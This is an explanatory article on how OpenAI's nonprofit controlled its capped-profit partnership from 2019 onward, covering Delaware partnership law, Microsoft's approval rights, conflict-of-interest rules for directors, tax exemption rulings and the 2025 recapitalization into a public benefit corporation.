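# Nonprofit control and conflict-of-interest rules in the 2019 OpenAI partnership

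## The companies and the board in the 2019 arrangement

OpenAI, the San Francisco artificial intelligence company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, was founded as a nonprofit in December 2015. In March 2019 it moved most of its staff into a new limited partnership that could take money from investors and that the nonprofit controlled. Because investors' interests might conflict with the charitable mission, OpenAI set two conditions for the nonprofit's board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where such a conflict might arise. The arrangement lasted, with several changes of legal form, until October 2025, when OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit now appoints and removes that corporation's directors,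 on terms that the California Attorney General (2025) recorded in a memorandum with OpenAI.

### Why a charity wanted investors

The nonprofit, OpenAI Inc., is a Delaware corporation. Like other corporations, it can own property, employ people and sign contracts, but it has no owners. Its certificate of incorporation, dated 8 December 2015, is part of OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity registry. Under the certificate, OpenAI Inc. has no stock, its property is permanently dedicated to its charitable purposes, and no part of its income may benefit a director, an officer or any other private person. If it closes, whatever remains after its debts are paid goes to another charity or to a government body.

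A nonprofit corporation can accept gifts but cannot promise anyone a share of its profits. By 2018, OpenAI's leaders doubted that gifts would be enough. In a court filing against Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, OpenAI (2025) said that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever then thought they needed $10 billion to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems generally smarter than humans. That figure comes from a party to a lawsuit, but it fits OpenAI's statement when it announced the partnership that it expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff (OpenAI, 2019).

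The partnership offered investors and employees a capped return. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 in the first round, so a person who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor in advance and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds.

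### From the nonprofit to the partnership

In a limited partnership, the general partner manages the business, can make contracts on its behalf and is liable for its debts. The limited partners share in the returns and ordinarily risk only what they put in, but they have no general right to manage. The partnership agreement, a contract among the partners, sets each side's powers, duties and payouts. In OpenAI LP, the limited partners were the investors and the employees.

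OpenAI LP's legal general partner was OpenAI GP LLC, a limited liability company (LLC) whose only owner was OpenAI Inc. The board directed OpenAI Inc., which controlled OpenAI GP LLC, which in turn managed OpenAI LP. A likely reason for using an LLC is to protect the charity's assets. A charity that serves as general partner itself is liable for the partnership's debts, and an LLC normally shields it from that liability.

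OpenAI's 2019 announcement omitted OpenAI GP LLC and named OpenAI Inc. itself as the general partner. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2020), the annual form that US charities must make public, instead lists OpenAI GP LLC as the direct controlling entity of OpenAI LP. Both descriptions are defensible, because OpenAI GP LLC was a "disregarded entity" for tax purposes. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains that this status means an LLC with a single owner, here the nonprofit. The owner reports such a company's affairs as its own for federal income tax, so OpenAI answered "yes" in the same return when asked if it was a general or managing partner of OpenAI LP. Anyone signing a contract with the partnership, or suing its general partner, would have dealt with the LLC.

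The nonprofit controlled the partnership as its general partner, regardless of how much of it the nonprofit owned. Aprill and colleagues infer from a tax disclosure that it owned 50 percent or less. In the California version of the 2020 return, OpenAI (2020) reported that the nonprofit contributed a license in exchange for its controlling interest as general partner. It also reported that it had an independent appraisal of the license and that a majority of the nonprofit's independent directors approved the deal.

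### Changes to the companies, 2018 to 2023

The partnership existed for almost six months before OpenAI announced it. Most of the dates below come from Musk's 2024 federal complaint, which HackerNoon (2024) reproduced. In a court filing, OpenAI gave the same dates for OpenAI Inc., OpenAI LP and OpenAI Global, and confirmed the January 2023 conversion, which Musk had alleged only "on information and belief". The original name, SummerSafe, comes from the complaint. OpenAI's filing gives the same formation date but mentions only the name OpenAI L.P.

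| Date | Event | Place in the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2015 | Formation of OpenAI Inc. | The nonprofit |
| 19 September 2018 | Formation of SummerSafe LP, later OpenAI LP | The partnership |
| 19 September 2018 | Formation of OpenAI GP LLC | General partner |
| 19 September 2018 | Formation of Aestas LLC | By 2023, a holding company for employees' interests |
| 11 March 2019 | Public announcement of OpenAI LP | About 100 employees at the time |
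| 17 September 2020 | Formation of OpenAI LLC | Subsidiary of the partnership, taxable as a corporation |
| 28 December 2022 | Formation of OpenAI Global LLC | Company in which Microsoft had a minority interest |
| 23 January 2023 | Conversion of OpenAI LP into OpenAI OpCo LLC | The former partnership, now an LLC |
| 10 February 2023 | Formation of Aestas Management Company LLC | Vehicle for some holders of Aestas interests |
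| 17 March 2023 | Formation of OpenAI Holdings LLC | Holding company |

Accounts of the later structure sometimes differ. Writing in January 2024, Aprill and colleagues still describe the partnership as the majority owner of a company partly owned by Microsoft. They call this company OpenAI LLC, which is the name of the separate subsidiary from 2020. Fortune (2023) reviewed a chart from late 2022 in which the nonprofit governed a holding company owned by employees and minority investors, including Microsoft. The chart predates OpenAI Holdings LLC, so it may have shown a planned structure.

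The January 2023 conversion to an LLC also changed the parties' titles. An LLC's owners are called "members" rather than general or limited partners, and a manager can do the work of a general partner. Aprill and colleagues identify OpenAI GP LLC as the manager of the company in which Microsoft held its interest, so the nonprofit stayed at the top of the chain, with a manager in place of a general partner.

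Some of the 2019 wording also survived. The notice at the front of the partnership documents put the general partner's duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The cover of Aestas's April 2023 agreement has nearly the same sentence, with "the Company" in place of the general partner (Aestas, 2023). The agreement clearly concerns employees, since Aestas may require a holder to withdraw once neither the holder nor the holder's family affiliates work for OpenAI OpCo or its affiliates. It is unclear from the pages in circulation whether the new contracts also include the two conditions on directors' stakes.

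### How a board without shareholders acts

OpenAI Inc. has no shareholders to elect or replace its directors. Under its bylaws of January 2016, which OpenAI filed in California along with the certificate, the corporation's "members" are the directors in office at any given time. The members elect the directors each year, set their number, and can remove any of them with or without cause. Only the members can amend the bylaws. The board therefore chooses its own successors, and investors and employees have no vote.

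The certificate complicates this, because its seventh article states that the corporation has no members. OpenAI has also been inconsistent. In its return for 2020, it answered that it had no members and that no members or other such persons had the power to elect directors, but in its 2025 court filing it described Musk as having become a "member" of the nonprofit. The general rule in section 102(a)(4) of the Delaware General Corporation Law is that a corporation without stock has members, whom the bylaws may identify, although a lack of members does not invalidate the corporation's acts. On either reading, the same people choose the directors and only the procedure differs, because members can act in writing by majority and a board cannot.

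The board normally has to meet to act. The president, who is chief executive under the bylaws, or any two directors can call a special meeting. Every director must receive four days' notice by first-class mail, or 48 hours' notice in person, by telephone or electronically. The notice must give the date, place and time, but the bylaws do not require an agenda. Directors may attend by telephone or video. A director who attends gives up any complaint about late notice, unless he or she came to object at the start.

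The quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid decision, is a majority of the directors in office, and a majority of those present decides. A board can also act without a meeting, but only if every director consents in writing, as in section 141(f) of the Delaware statute. Members can act in writing without unanimous consent. Under section 228, they need no meeting or prior notice once enough of them have signed to carry the vote at a meeting with everyone present. The table applies these rules to a board of eight, the size in March 2019, and to a board of six, the size in November 2023.

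| Way of acting | Prior notice | Board of eight | Board of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board meeting | 48 hours, or four days by mail | Quorum of 5; at least 3 votes | Quorum of 4; at least 3 votes |
| Board, in writing | None | All 8 | All 6 |
| Members, in writing | None | 5 signatures | 4 signatures |

The lowest totals apply only when a bare quorum attends. When everyone attends, a board of eight needs five votes and a board of six needs four.

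The board elects and removes officers, including the president. The members can remove directors, but the bylaws let the board do so only as far as the certificate of incorporation permits, and the 2015 certificate contains no such permission. If OpenAI Inc. had no members, the published documents would leave it unclear who could remove a director.

Another reason to read the 2016 bylaws with caution is that they allow at most seven directors, while the board OpenAI listed in March 2019 had eight. Presumably the members had raised the limit by then. If so, the published text was out of date on at least one point before the partnership became public, and it may have been out of date on others by 2023.

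### Which documents are public

| Document | What is available |
|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation, 2015 | Full text |
| Bylaws, January 2016 | Full text; no later version in the same filing |
| Amended certificate, 2020 | Quotations, including the statement of purpose |
| Federal tax returns | Full text, signed under penalty of perjury |
| OpenAI LP partnership agreement | Excerpts |
| Aestas LLC agreement, April 2023 | Cover page and some pages on transfers, withdrawal and vesting |
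| Court filings in Musk's lawsuit | Full text, containing each side's allegations |

The amended certificate changed the nonprofit's stated purpose from the 2015 one, funding research, development and distribution of AI technology, to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the later purpose in opposing OpenAI's restructuring plans.

The partnership agreement is the most important document on the list and among the least visible. In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI showed two passages from its investor and employee paperwork, one on the priority of the mission and one on the nonprofit's control. In its California return, OpenAI also quoted the cover sheet's advice to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". The two conditions on directors' stakes do not appear as contract language in either document. OpenAI summarized them in two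 sentences of the announcement, without defining a financial stake or explaining who decides when a conflict exists.

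## What control as general partner gave the nonprofit

The nonprofit controlled OpenAI LP in the sense that it had the legal power to manage the business, which included running its operations, signing its contracts and deciding what happened to its money. This power differs from a right to a share of the returns, from a majority of the shares, and from practical influence, such as that of a funder a company cannot easily replace. In an ordinary company these tend to go together, because the people who own most of the shares also elect the board. In OpenAI LP they were separate, since the nonprofit managed the partnership through OpenAI GP LLC while investors and employees apparently held at least half of the ownership.

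### Delaware's rules for general and limited partners

Delaware's limited partnership statute supplied the default rules for OpenAI LP, most of which partners can replace in their agreement. Section 17-403, in the Delaware Code's *General Partners* subchapter, gives a general partner the rights and powers of a partner in an ordinary partnership, where every partner can normally take part in management. A general partner can delegate any or all of this power to employees, officers, a committee or an outside manager and remain the general partner. OpenAI GP LLC could therefore leave daily work to executives and still overrule them, unless it had delegated its power irrevocably, which the section also permits. No public document suggests that it did.

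Limited partners have much less power. Under section 17-302(f) of the Delaware Code's *Limited Partners* subchapter, they vote only on matters that the statute or an agreement assigns to them, or that the general partner puts to them. An agreement can deny them any vote. They can request the partnership's tax returns, a list of partners and financial information, but the general partner can withhold trade secrets and anything it believes in good faith could damage the business.

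Under Section 17-303, a limited partner who takes part in controlling the business can become liable to outsiders who reasonably mistook that partner for a general partner. The section lists conduct that does not carry this risk, including advising the general partner and voting on a merger, a sale of assets or the removal of the general partner. Under Section 17-303(e), the list creates no rights, so an investor's right to vote on removing the general partner must come from another source.

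Section 17-402 lists the events that end a general partner's position, such as withdrawal, bankruptcy and, for an LLC, dissolution. Other partners can remove a general partner only "in accordance with the partnership agreement", so they cannot vote it out unless the agreement has a removal clause. They also cannot easily add a rival general partner, because section 17-401(b) requires every existing partner's consent unless the agreement provides otherwise.

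The Delaware legislature last amended sections 17-303 and 17-402 before 2019. It amended section 17-403 in 2021, so its current wording may differ slightly from the text in force when the partnership began.

### The decisions this power reached

Under the notice at the front of the investors' and employees' documents, which Aprill and colleagues reproduce, the general partner is "free to re-invest any or all" of the cash flow in research, development and related expenses, "without any obligation to the Limited Partners". The general partner could therefore keep cash in the business, and investors could not demand a payment merely because the business had money. The notice refers to section 6.4 of the operating entity's partnership agreement for details, but that section is not public.

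The nonprofit's power to choose and dismiss the chief executive follows from the general partner's default power to manage the partnership, together with the board's power under the nonprofit's bylaws to elect and remove the nonprofit's own officers. No published clause in the partnership documents grants it. The partnership agreement could have limited this power, for example by requiring investors to approve a new chief executive, but there is no public evidence that it did.

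The default rule for admitting investors, however, limits the general partner's control. Under section 17-301(b), a person who buys an interest from the partnership needs the consent of all partners to become a limited partner, unless the agreement provides otherwise. Employees were partners, so the default would have given each of them a veto over every funding round. OpenAI's agreement almost certainly replaced this rule. The partnership admitted Microsoft four months after its public announcement, but the clause governing new investors remains unpublished.

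Selling assets falls within ordinary management by default, so the general partner could sell equipment or license software without asking the investors. Selling the whole business, however, might have counted as one of the structural decisions that did need their approval.

### Investors' approval rights

The best evidence on these approvals comes from exhibits in Musk's lawsuit. GeekWire, a technology news site, examined more than 200 of them, among them an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019. According to the memo, the deal gave Microsoft the right to approve or refuse certain "Major Decisions", including a restructuring, a payout to partners, a merger or the closure of the business. The exhibits are a partial record that Musk's side selected, but a Microsoft executive confirmed under oath that the rights existed.

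Approval required a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution. GeekWire puts Microsoft's share of the contributions at 85 percent. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, put it at more than 90 percent of the initial investments. They also report testimony that every limited partner had the same rights over major decisions. On either figure, Microsoft alone could give or withhold that approval. If 85 percent corresponds to Microsoft's full $1 billion, the other limited partners had contributed about $176 million, and new investors would have had to add roughly $824 million before Microsoft lost its majority.

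These rights let Microsoft block proposals such as a merger, but not make proposals of its own or take over management. The general partner could keep money in the business on its own authority, but apparently needed approval to pay it out to partners. Fortune (2025) is therefore right that investors had no vote on management decisions, but it omits their say over the structure.

GeekWire's list of major decisions does not include removing the general partner or choosing the chief executive. The list may be incomplete, and the agreement could contain a removal clause. But on the public evidence, investors could block some of the nonprofit's decisions but not replace it as the controlling party.

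### Control with half or less of the ownership

The nonprofit could own a small part of OpenAI LP and still direct all of it, because a general partner's power to manage comes from its position, not the size of its stake. Under section 17-401(a) of the Delaware Code, a person can be a partnership's only general partner without contributing money or acquiring an interest in it, unless the agreement provides otherwise.

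How much it owned is less certain. The inference by Aprill and colleagues that the nonprofit held 50 percent or less depends on an answer in its tax return about OpenAI LLC, the subsidiary taxed as a corporation:

1. A charity must disclose whether each related corporation is a "controlled entity" under section 512(b)(13) of the tax code.
2. A corporation meets that definition if the charity owns more than half of it, directly or through other entities.
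3. The nonprofit's ownership of OpenAI LLC ran through the partnership. A charity with 40 percent of a partnership that owns all of a corporation counts as owning 40 percent of the corporation.
4. OpenAI answered that OpenAI LLC was not a controlled entity. If the partnership owned all of OpenAI LLC, the nonprofit must have owned half of the partnership or less.

The last step depends on how much of the subsidiary the partnership owned. Aprill and colleagues say Microsoft owned 49 percent of OpenAI LLC. If the partnership owned only the remaining 51 percent, the nonprofit could have owned up to about 98 percent of the partnership and still given the same answer. This problem is probably not serious, because Microsoft's 49 percent appears to have been in OpenAI Global, which they call OpenAI LLC, and the most recent return they had was for 2021, before OpenAI Global existed.

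Other evidence suggests a much smaller holding. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites a November 2023 news report that put the nonprofit's stake at about 2 percent, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed. A single percentage also describes the nonprofit's position poorly, because the nonprofit was to receive all the profit above the investors' caps. It might receive little if profits were modest and most of them if profits were enormous, but its power to manage the business was the same in both cases.

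Tax law gave the nonprofit a further reason to keep that power. In two examples that Aprill and colleagues discuss, control over the charitable activity mattered more than a majority stake. The first is *St. David's Health Care Systems*, a 2003 federal appeals case about a charity that put its hospital assets into a partnership with a for-profit company. The court was willing to presume that a partnership's work mainly served charitable purposes if the charity retained control. The second is a 2004 tax ruling on a university that owned half of a teacher-training company. The university and its commercial partner chose equal numbers of directors, but the university alone approved the curriculum, the instructors and the standards for completing a course. The university kept its tax exemption.

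Musk's 2025 offer also shows that control was separate from the right to returns. Burnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* that Musk bid $97.4 billion for the assets of the controlling nonprofit, and that OpenAI rejected the bid. Buying out investors or employees would have given him a claim on returns but would not have made him the manager.

### The change from general partner to manager

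OpenAI GP LLC stayed in charge after the January 2023 conversion to an LLC, now as manager. Crouse (2025), in *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, describes much the same chain of control more than two years later. A holding company for the nonprofit, employees and investors owned a majority of OpenAI Global, and Microsoft had a minority economic interest.

The conversion to an LLC changed the legal basis of the nonprofit's control. A limited partnership must have a general partner, and the statute gives that partner the power to manage unless the agreement takes it away. An LLC doesn't need a manager. Under section 18-402 of Delaware's LLC statute, the owners manage the company unless their agreement provides otherwise, and those with more than half of the profits decide. If the nonprofit held half or less, the other owners could have outvoted it under that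 default. Its control after the conversion therefore depended on the clause in the operating agreement that appointed OpenAI GP LLC as manager.

Microsoft's approval rights also survived the conversion. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, testified in a deposition reported by GeekWire that these rights covered the 2025 recapitalization.

### Microsoft's money without a vote

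Microsoft had a very large economic interest in OpenAI but no seat on its board. According to GeekWire, it agreed in July 2019 to invest $1 billion, with an option to add another $1 billion. In return, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a commercial license to its technology. In March 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion, and in January 2023 it agreed to invest another $10 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) puts the total at about $13 billion through early 2023. In planning documents from that time, Microsoft set a target return of $92 billion, about seven times the investment.

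Wetter nevertheless testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights". After the board dismissed and reinstated Altman in November 2023, Microsoft was to receive an observer's seat, which would let it attend the nonprofit's board meetings but not vote. The board also could have damaged Microsoft's investment by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI, which would have cut Microsoft off from future models under the contracts in force until 2025.

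Microsoft's approval rights limited the nonprofit's legal control. The nonprofit could not restructure or merge the business without Microsoft's consent, however well funded it was. The exclusive cloud contract had a narrower legal effect. It left the nonprofit in charge but committed the business to one supplier, even if its management changed.

The need for more money put a different kind of pressure on OpenAI. Mira Murati, then vice president of applied AI and partnerships, wrote in her notes that OpenAI's most-cited goal in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. According to GeekWire's account of her deposition, Altman told her that meeting it was important to keep Microsoft investing. In February 2021, while negotiating an earlier round, Altman had told Microsoft's team that he was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet". No known clause obliged the nonprofit to accept a revenue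 target or softer terms. Its board could have refused, but OpenAI might then have had less money and computing power.

Delaware law does little to restrain this sort of influence. Section 17-303(b)(2) of the Delaware Code lets a limited partner advise a general partner, or even cause it to act, without becoming liable as a general partner. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports Musk's allegation that Microsoft gained leverage by making OpenAI "inextricably dependent" on its cloud. The trial did not settle whether that leverage was improper, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge accepted the verdict, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains. Microsoft depended on OpenAI too, and GeekWire reports from the trial that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had worried about this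 in internal emails.

OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's money and computing weakened the nonprofit's control mainly in practice, while Microsoft's approval rights weakened it in law. In 2025 the two reinforced each other. OpenAI was counting on an investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank, and the investment was conditional on completing the recapitalization by the end of the year. Because the recapitalization needed Microsoft's approval, OpenAI's need for the money made Microsoft's veto more valuable.

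### The 2025 recapitalization

The plan OpenAI announced in December 2024 would have ended the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would have run the business, while the nonprofit ran charitable programs in areas such as health care, education and science. The board changed the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In a May 2025 letter to the California Attorney General, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit would control the new corporation and become a significant shareholder in it.

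The transaction closed on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent of OpenAI Group PBC, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47 percent. The foundation also received a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. In its settlement with Microsoft, OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new cloud work. An independent panel must now verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft keeps its intellectual property rights through 2032 regardless.

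The foundation's power comes from a separate class of stock, Class N. Its 26 percent stake would not be enough to control an ordinary corporation. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors, and the power to remove them, as long as the foundation holds the Class N shares. Delaware News (2025) lists the same powers among the commitments that Delaware's attorney general secured before agreeing not to object.

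Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit's board could vote to dismiss the chief executive and carry out the decision through OpenAI GP LLC. The corporation's own board now chooses and dismisses its chief executive. If that board refuses to act, the nonprofit can remove directors, appoint others and wait for the new board to vote. The nonprofit can still reach the same result, but it needs at least one more decision by people who also owe duties to the corporation.

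| Decision | General partner or manager, 2019–2025 | Class N shares, since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Managing the business | OpenAI GP LLC, under the nonprofit's board | The corporation's board |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The nonprofit, through OpenAI GP LLC | The corporation's board, whose directors the nonprofit can replace |
| Keeping or paying out cash | Kept by the general partner alone; payouts apparently needed investors' approval | The corporation's board |
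| Bringing in investors | Under unpublished terms | The corporation's board; the nonprofit must approve most new stock that votes on directors |
| Selling or merging the business | Proposed by the nonprofit; mergers needed investors' approval | Proposed by the corporation; the nonprofit must approve |
| Halting a model release | Part of the general power to manage | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee |

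The corporation now proposes any sale or merger and the nonprofit can refuse it, whereas previously the nonprofit proposed and the investors could refuse. The nonprofit must also approve changes to the corporation's stated mission and governance guidelines. It kept the most direct authority over safety, since its committee can require the corporation to hold back a model. According to Lopatto and Field, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested a delay twice.

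GeekWire describes the nonprofit as a minority shareholder in a company it once controlled, while OpenAI says the nonprofit still controls the business. Both descriptions have some basis, because the nonprofit can decide who sits on the corporation's board but no longer has a general power to manage the corporation outside safety and security. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, calls the new arrangement a significant downgrade from management-level control.

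The nonprofit's power to remove directors is also not exclusive. Not For Private Gain cites a clause in the corporation's certificate of incorporation that lets two-thirds of the shareholders remove a director. Shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which would be three directors on a board of ten, and the nonprofit would still choose the replacements. If votes follow the holdings at closing, removing a director over the nonprofit's objection would take about 90 percent of all the other shares, and Microsoft alone could prevent it. New share issues could change these figures.

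Most directors sit on both boards, so if the nonprofit's board used its power to replace the corporation's directors, it would mostly be removing its own members from the corporation's board. The memorandum with California required that, within a year of the recapitalization, at least one director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain (2026) found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not yet named such a director.

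The Class N powers last only as long as the nonprofit keeps the shares, and its board can give them up. The nonprofit must notify the California Attorney General at least 21 days before consenting to an amendment that would remove its sole right to appoint directors. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the nonprofit will keep its appointment and removal powers after the sale.

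## Whom the directors had to serve, and who could hold them to it

A general partner normally owes fiduciary duties to its limited partners, so it must manage the business carefully and loyally for their benefit, which in most partnerships is financial. A charity's directors owe their fiduciary duties to the charity and its purpose. OpenAI's board could face both sets of duties at once. If it had held back a profitable model because it considered the model unsafe, the directors would have been doing their duty to OpenAI Inc., but OpenAI GP LLC, acting on their instructions, could have been breaching its duty to the investors.

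### When directors owe duties to investors

Formally, OpenAI GP LLC owed the duty to investors, rather than the individual members of the nonprofit's board. But Delaware courts sometimes extend such duties to the people who control a general partner. In *In re USACafes* (1991), investors in a restaurant partnership alleged that directors of its corporate general partner received side payments from the buyer of the business and then accepted a low price. Delaware's Court of Chancery let the claim proceed. It held that directors who control a partnership's property through a general partner owe duties to the partnership and its limited partners. At a minimum, they cannot use that control to benefit themselves at the partnership's expense.

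The court later applied this reasoning to a general partner's officers and affiliates in *Wallace v. Wood* (1999), and to the people who controlled an LLC's managing company in *Feeley v. NHAOCG* (2012). OpenAI had one more layer than USACafes, because its board ran the nonprofit that owned the general partner. That layer alone probably would not have protected the directors, since the cases depend on who controls the property.

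The duty is narrow, however, and mostly concerns self-dealing. A claim for breaching it would be weak against a director who has no financial stake and delays a product for safety reasons, because she gains nothing from the delay. The claim would be much stronger against a director who holds a stake and votes for a payout to himself.

### The mission-first clause and section 6.4

OpenAI dealt with the conflict in its contracts with investors and employees. The opening notice, which Aprill and colleagues reproduce, gave the mission and the Charter's principles "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" and left the details to section 6.4 of the partnership agreement. In its announcement, OpenAI said the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the Charter's aims, and that all investors and employees signed agreements putting the Charter first, even if this cost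 them some or all of their financial stake.

Under section 17-1101(d) of Delaware's limited partnership statute, a partnership agreement can expand, restrict or eliminate the duties of a partner "or other person". The words "other person" allow the agreement to cover directors, who are not partners. The legislature added the power to eliminate duties in 2004, after the Delaware Supreme Court doubted in *Gotham Partners v. Hallwood* (2002) that partners could do so. Section 17-1101(f) also lets an agreement remove liability for a breach while leaving the duty in place.

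An agreement cannot eliminate the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, or excuse a bad-faith violation of it. Courts use this covenant to fill gaps with terms the parties would have agreed to if they had considered the matter, but not to override what the contract provides. In *Dieckman v. Regency* (2017), a partnership agreement had replaced fiduciary duties with approval procedures for conflicted deals. An investor alleged that the general partner had obtained the approvals by misleading investors and using a conflicted committee. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, because investors who accept such procedures can assume that the general partner will not subvert the procedures.

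Because section 6.4 is not public, it is unclear how much of this freedom OpenAI used. The table shows what an investor could still have claimed under three possible versions of that section.

| Possible effect of section 6.4 | Duty to investors | Remaining claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the mission above profit | Survives where it does not conflict with the mission | Self-dealing and other disloyalty unrelated to the mission |
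| Eliminates fiduciary duties | None | Breach of the agreement's terms or of the implied covenant |
| Removes liability for damages | Survives | A court order, but damages only for bad-faith violations of the implied covenant |

The public wording best fits a ranking of duties, since calling one obligation "primary" suggests that lesser ones remain. Delaware courts also generally expect clear language before they treat fiduciary duties as eliminated. If the duties were ranked, investors could not have complained that the board gave up profit for safety, but they could have challenged a sale of OpenAI's technology at a low price to a director's own company.

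### How the wording changed by 2023

The substitution of "the Company" for the general partner in Aestas's April 2023 notice affected more than one term. OpenAI GP LLC managed Aestas.

| Term | 2019 notice | Aestas notice, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty to the mission | The general partner | The company, meaning Aestas |
| Who has no obligation to make a profit | The general partner | The company |
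| Whose cash can go into research | The operating entity's or the partnership's | OpenAI Global's or the company's |
| Where the details are | Section 6.4 of the operating entity's agreement | Section 6.4 of the Aestas agreement |

The 2019 wording directly covered the party that made the decisions, whose duties an investor would most likely invoke in a lawsuit. The Aestas notice does not mention the manager, OpenAI GP LLC. A member suing OpenAI GP LLC could have argued that it still owed a duty of loyalty even though the company had no obligation to make a profit. OpenAI GP LLC would presumably have replied that a company acts through its manager, so Aestas could put the mission first only if its manager did. Delaware's LLC statute gives owners much the same freedom to change duties, so the answer was probably in section 6.4 of the Aestas agreement.

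The drafters may not have intended the change to have any legal effect. An LLC has no general partner, and OpenAI's 2019 announcement had already described the obligation as the partnership's. Still, they could have written "the Manager", a term they used elsewhere in the agreement. They also gave the company "Sole Discretion" over some decisions. Delaware agreements often define that phrase to free the decision-maker from fiduciary duties, but Aestas's definition is not public.

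Altman signed the Aestas agreement twice for OpenAI GP LLC, which acted once as manager and once as attorney-in-fact for the existing members. Delaware courts tend to read unclear terms against the drafter when investors had no part in negotiating them. That would have helped an employee more than Microsoft, which negotiated its own deal.

In a May 2025 letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Not For Private Gain (2025) argues that the operating company had changed its fiduciary duties by contract to match the nonprofit's. The letter relies on the sentence that also appears on the Aestas cover, and its signatories acknowledge that the operating agreement is not public. That sentence supports the claim that the mission came first, but it does not establish that the company's other duties matched the nonprofit's.

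### Why tax law favored a mission-first partnership

OpenAI Inc. also needed to protect its tax exemption. An exempt charity must operate for charitable purposes and cannot exist mainly to enrich private people. When a charity works through an entity taxed as a partnership, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) treats the partnership's activities as partly the charity's own. A partnership run for its investors could therefore endanger the exemption.

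In Revenue Ruling 98-15 (1998), the IRS compared two charities that had each put a hospital into a venture with a for-profit company. The first charity chose three of its venture's five board members, and the venture's documents put benefit to the community ahead of profit. That charity kept its tax exemption. The second chose only half of its venture's board, the documents contained no such priority, and a subsidiary of the for-profit company managed the hospital. The IRS concluded that the second charity would lose its exemption. Like the first venture, OpenAI's arrangement gave the charity control and put the mission first in the contract.

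In *Redlands Surgical Services* (1999), the US Tax Court denied an exemption to a charity because it had given for-profit partners effective control of a surgery partnership. In *St. David's*, the appeals court sent the case back for trial because the evidence did not settle whether the charity had kept control. A jury later found for the charity.

Aprill and colleagues explain that Revenue Ruling 2004-51, which concerned the university and its teacher-training company, did not strictly apply to OpenAI because it covers LLCs taxed as partnerships. OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, and OpenAI LLC was taxed as a corporation, which also kept the subsidiary's business income from counting as the nonprofit's own. The facts also differed. The university had put only an insubstantial part of its activities into the venture, while OpenAI had moved most of its staff into the partnership. This made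 OpenAI's situation closer to the hospital cases, which involved the charity's main work. Revenue Ruling 98-15 also concerned LLCs, but Redlands and St. David's involved partnerships, so OpenAI had good reason to keep control even where neither ruling strictly applied.

OpenAI nevertheless followed the approach of the 2004 ruling. In its return for 2021, it reported that the partnership agreement required the partnership "to give priority to exempt purposes over maximizing profits for the other participants". The agreement also barred activities that would jeopardize the nonprofit's tax exemption, and it required contracts with the nonprofit to be on terms that unrelated parties would agree to, or better for the nonprofit. In the same return, OpenAI reported that it had no written policy on joint ventures with its controlled partnership.

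The return is stronger evidence than the notice that the mission's priority was binding, because in it OpenAI described to a federal agency an enforceable requirement of the agreement. The notice's warning that the company "may never make a profit" could be read as an ordinary risk disclosure. But tax law would not necessarily hold OpenAI to its particular mission, because the IRS generally asks whether a charity serves a valid exempt purpose, and a charity can report a change of purpose on its annual return.

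### The investors' threatened suit in November 2023

On 20 November 2023, three days after the board dismissed Altman, Reuters reported that some investors were consulting lawyers about possible action against the directors. They feared losing their money if the company collapsed. Almost all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to quit, and the company had recently been valued at $80 billion to $90 billion. The investors did not publicly set out a claim, and no such suit is known to have followed.

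Investors could have tried to sue OpenAI GP LLC for breach of fiduciary duty, with a related claim against the directors under *USACafes*. By then the main companies were LLCs, but section 18-1101 of the LLC statute has the same exception for the implied covenant. The mission-first clause would have been the first obstacle, because investors had accepted that they might lose money for the sake of the mission. No known clause gave them a say in choosing the chief executive.

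A claim of self-dealing would also have been weak. Aprill and colleagues note that most of the directors who removed Altman were independent and had no interest in the for-profit companies. Investors might instead have alleged carelessness, for example that the board acted without considering how employees would respond. But *USACafes* does not clearly impose a duty of care on directors, and a judgment against OpenAI GP LLC might have been worth little, because its known role was to manage OpenAI's businesses. Altman's return within days would also have made the loss hard to measure.

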